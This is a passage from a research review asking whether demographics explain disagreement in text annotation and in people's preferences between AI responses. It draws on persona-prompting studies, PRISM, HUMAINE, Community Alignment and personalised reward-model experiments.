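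Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues made that comparison with Llama 3 before any fine-tuning. Descriptions improved the 8B model's politeness predictions by about 3 points of macro F1 but made no difference or did slight harm on the other four tasks. With the 70B model, predictions improved slightly on three tasks but got worse on safety and offensiveness.

More detailed descriptions haven't solved the problem. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes on five open models. On the Kumar data, four of the models agreed better with annotators when given a few well-chosen attributes, and the best agreement score rose from 0.276 to 0.323. But eight attributes make 255 combinations, and picking the best of so many will produce some gain by luck. Including all eight was never the best option. On politeness, four of the five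 models did best with no demographic information, and adding race lowered one model's score from 0.349 to 0.252.

Persona prompting might still be useful for simulating groups, even if it fails for individuals. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models on intimacy, offensiveness and politeness. They compared the spread of a model's likely answers with the spread of ratings from the group described in the prompt. For models trained to follow instructions, describing a group in the prompt had a small effect on average, but it moved the models closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, especially on offensiveness. Each text had only about six ratings, so a minority group's spread was often based on one person's rating. The researchers checked their comparisons with methods designed to allow for this.

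Such failures may arise partly because an attribute in a prompt brings unwanted associations with it. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* that changing a simulated person's attitude to risk also changed the person's choice of phone-case colour. In five open models, this kind of spillover persisted in 38% to 76% of test scenarios even when the prompt stated that the person had no preference about the unrelated matter. Telling a model an annotator's race could likewise change its answers in ways unrelated to how people of that race rate texts.

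The 2026 tests of annotation used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may interpret personas better. But how well any model can predict a label from a person's age or race is limited by how strongly those attributes are related to the label. That limit may be higher than Hu and Collier's simple regressions suggest, but better prompting alone won't remove it.

Letting a language model invent the missing details doesn't help either. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated the 2024 US presidential election with increasingly detailed personas. The least detailed, which had only age, sex, race and state drawn from census data, came closest to the real result. With the most detailed model-written biographies, every simulated state voted Democratic.

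## Whether the finding extends to preferences between AI responses

The sceptics' fourth premise is that the other three also apply to preferences between AI responses. The evidence for this is more limited than the evidence on annotation, partly because choosing between responses is a different task from rating a text.

### What changes when people choose

On a rating scale, one group can differ from another by being stricter about everything. In a choice between two responses, that strictness cancels out because it affects both responses equally. Age, for example, can affect the choice only if older people favour something that one response has and the other lacks, such as a warmer tone. Similarly, the differences in individual strictness that accounted for about 16 percentage points of the variance in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings would make no difference to a choice. We therefore can't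 assume that the shares of variance that annotation studies attribute to demographics or to individuals apply to preferences.

The material also differs, because language models generate the options, which may resemble one another. People often write their own prompts, so two groups may seem to prefer different models only because they ask about different things. Unlike in DICES, usually only one person judges each set of responses, so researchers can't tell whether someone else would have chosen differently.

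### Groups and individuals in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening prompt, rated up to four models' responses on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about something controversial, two about their values and two about anything they liked, a mix that should have brought out disagreement.

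People's backgrounds somewhat influenced what they talked about. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than anyone else. Of the identity coefficients, 11% were significant at the 1% level, about eleven times as many as chance would produce. But the groups also had many topics in common. Of the clusters of similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would have made them.

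The ranking of the models also varied by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the US. Some of this variation is probably chance. In random samples of 100 people, the rankings were so noisy that the top ten models were hard to separate. The regions outside the UK and US samples had about 900 participants between them, so many of the regional groups can't have been much larger than 100 people.

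Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe the variation between random samples as idiosyncratic, but it combines people's lasting tastes with momentary noise and the topics they happened to choose. Their finding that no model suited everyone also reflects all three. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite against three others picked at random.

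The study also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. In the US, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that the whole population liked less than the models chosen by representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people did slightly better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white.

### Human-like tone and stated wishes

The most direct evidence that demographics don't matter comes from *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025), which measured how human-like responses sound. Its metric, HumT, compares the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, gives to a text after "he said" or "she said" with the probability it gives after "it said". A greeting, for example, scores higher than a piece of code. In PRISM, the responses people preferred were about 4% less human-like than those they rejected. Cheng and colleagues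 found no significant differences in this preference by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

This test covers only one feature of style and leaves out country, religion, education and politics. The main text gives no effect sizes, so there could still be modest differences between groups. The feature is also only weakly related to people's choices overall, which makes such differences hard to detect.

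People do disagree about whether AI should be human-like when asked what they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that PRISM participants wrote for an imaginary AI model. Human-likeness came up in 15% of them. Of the people who mentioned it, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. Neither age nor gender was significantly related to their position, but with only 229 people the estimates were very imprecise. For example, support among people aged 35 to 44 was 22 percentage points lower than among those under 25, with a 95% confidence interval from 51 points lower to 7 points higher.

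Other wishes did vary between groups:

| What people asked for | Share of all participants | Difference between groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | +10.7 with a graduate degree; −13.3 in Latin America |
| Kindness and support | 23% | −12.5 among men; −8.8 with a graduate degree |
| Politeness | 22% | −5.6 among men; −11.2 with a graduate degree |
| Careful, critical thinking | 18% | +11.9 with a graduate degree; +21.4 in Germanic Europe |
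| Customisation | 12% | +19.2 in the Nordic countries |

These gaps are large compared with the overall shares, but they explain little of the variance. If half the participants were men, a gap of 12.5 points would explain about 2% of the variance in who asked for kindness and support. The 21-point gap for Germanic Europe would explain about 1.5% if one participant in twenty came from that region. These are rough calculations from the published gaps, and each considers only one attribute.

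The estimated gaps may be too large, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used the same answers to select the categories and to estimate the differences, which tends to exaggerate the differences. They call the analysis exploratory. On the other hand, sorting free text into values is error-prone, which lowers the share of the variation that any attribute can explain. Two people who coded the same answers had an agreement score of only 0.49, where 1 is perfect.

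People's stated preferences are also an unreliable guide to their choices. In PRISM, people's general statements about which qualities mattered were only weakly correlated with the reasons they gave for particular choices. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a sample of 50 conversations and found two in which the participant picked the response with the most factual errors.

### Different rankings for different ages

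*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, the largest study to find group differences. 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then picked a winner or declared a tie. Neither model in a comparison could therefore get easier questions than the other.

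Petrova and colleagues estimated a skill score for each model and adjusted it for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. They then measured how far each model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older group.

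A model's rank can differ greatly between demographic groups even when demographics explain very little of the variance in preferences. Suppose ten models have win rates between 49% and 51%. A model that wins 51% of its comparisons among younger people and 49% among older people could rank first in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Yet if the two groups were equal in size, age would explain only 0.04% of the variance in whether that model won. Even with win rates of 55% and 45%, age would explain just 1%. The rank shifts in HUMAINE could reflect differences this small, because many of its lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

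Chance contributes too, because each of the 22 demographic groups supplied only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 for each model. A win rate based on 150 comparisons has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The statistical method reduces this noise by pulling the groups' estimates towards the overall average. A comparison with randomly shuffled groups, like the control in Orlikowski and colleagues' 2023 experiment, would show how much of the 2.8 places is due to age.

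We can't tell from HUMAINE whether individuals differ more than groups do. Its statistical model has no term for the individual participant, and its 119,890 judgments on five questions come to about one comparison per person. That is too few to distinguish a person's stable preferences from passing ones.

The three researchers work for Prolific, a company that supplies research participants and benefits commercially if developers decide they need demographically balanced samples. They have published the data, so others can check the analysis.

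### When every option expresses the same values

All these studies of choices could make people look more alike than they are, because participants can choose only among the responses they are shown. Suppose two users each tell a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss," and one wants a reply that draws on their faith while the other wants secular advice. If all four candidate responses are secular, both users have to choose on some other basis, such as length, and their disagreement doesn't appear in the dataset.

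Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the responses to express opposite values or a balance between them, and the fourth was a standard response from Llama 3.3 70B. They focused on two contrasts from research on global values: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression.

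People's choices varied widely within every country, with many people in each of the four combinations of values. Nearly all of the 21 language models tested favoured secular and self-expressive answers in English, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, four ordinary responses from a model didn't include one that expressed traditional values, or one that expressed security values.

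The researchers then tested whether developers could teach a model such values from PRISM's prompts. They had GPT-4o pick the response closer to a given value, then trained models on its choices. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, the trained models barely moved towards that value. When the researchers had one model write four responses reflecting diverse values, the trained models beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o made all the choices, this experiment doesn't measure human disagreement, but it does show that training on even a consistent preference has little effect when the responses are too similar.

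The objection applies to individual differences as much as to group differences. Better options might reveal that religious and secular people want different things, but they might also reveal differences between two religious people. They would raise the demographic share relative to the individual share only if the hidden preferences were more closely tied to groups than the visible ones are. That is plausible for religious and political values, but the wide variation within each country suggests that nationality, at least, is a poor guide to what one person wants.

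Some of that variation must be noise, because each participant saw only about seven prompts for each contrast. If a response counts as 0, 0.5 or 1 according to the values it expresses, the average scores of people choosing at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Those scores would also form a single peak around the balanced position, with some people in every corner. So the spread alone doesn't show how much people differ in any lasting way.

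### Models fitted to one person's choices

If lasting individual differences matter, a model that learns from your own choices should suit you better than one that learns from everybody's. Personalised reward models apply this idea by scoring responses differently for each user. Some methods infer a latent representation of the user from past choices, and others summarise the user in words. Researchers usually evaluate these methods with simulated users, but *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used real people.

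After two years, 530 PRISM participants were invited back to compare four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One version was unmodified. Another was trained on the pooled choices of all PRISM participants. A third also had a learned code for each participant, much like an annotator ID, that adjusted the model to that person's past choices. The fourth received a written description of the participant, which either was purely demographic or also summarized their preferences.

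| Version | Share of first choices (25% by chance) | Rating out of 100, relative to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with personal codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from the pooled choices. Personal codes added only about 1.5 points, which was barely significant. This fits poorly with the sceptics' position, since annotator IDs had improved predictions far more in the annotation studies.

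There are several possible reasons. PRISM had a median of only six conversations per person, which isn't much to learn from, and its original responses probably hid many differences in values. Kirk, Liu and colleagues also point out that the pooled model may have learned which responses suit which prompts. If people with similar tastes ask similar questions, that model is already partly personalised. Another possibility is that people agree about much of what makes a response good.

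The written descriptions did worse than no personalisation. Versions that received only demographics had an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for those that also received a summary and 65 for the personal codes. But the versions given descriptions wrote shorter responses, and participants preferred longer ones. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the descriptions no longer made a significant difference to participants' choices or rankings. The experiment tests whether a fairly small model can write better responses when it knows someone's age, gender and employment status, not how well those attributes predict the person's choices.

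A second experiment came closer to testing prediction. GPT-4o ranked the four conversations after being given each participant's demographics, stated preferences and values. It identified the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time, so GPT-4o couldn't have predicted every choice even with a perfect profile. Some responses were also more popular overall, so its success may not have come entirely from the profile.

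### The missing share of variance

The main texts of the papers on PRISM, PRISM-X, HUMAINE and Community Alignment (the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released with their survey) don't report an R² for how much of the variance in people's choices demographics explain. They therefore offer no equivalent for AI preferences of Hu and Collier's figures.

Two published numbers could easily be mistaken for estimates of how much demographics explain individual preferences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues report an R² of 0.06 for PRISM's ratings, but this measures how much features such as length, formatting and refusals explain. Petrova and colleagues report that combinations of two attributes, such as age and politics, account for 7% to 50% of the variance in how often whole groups declared a tie, beyond each attribute's separate effect. This does not measure how individuals chose.

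Community Alignment could supply much of the missing data. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, with a median of 26 conversations per person, and the responses were designed to express different values. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers could estimate how much country, age or gender explains disagreement about the same responses. To separate lasting preferences from noise, they would also need some of those people to repeat the same comparisons.
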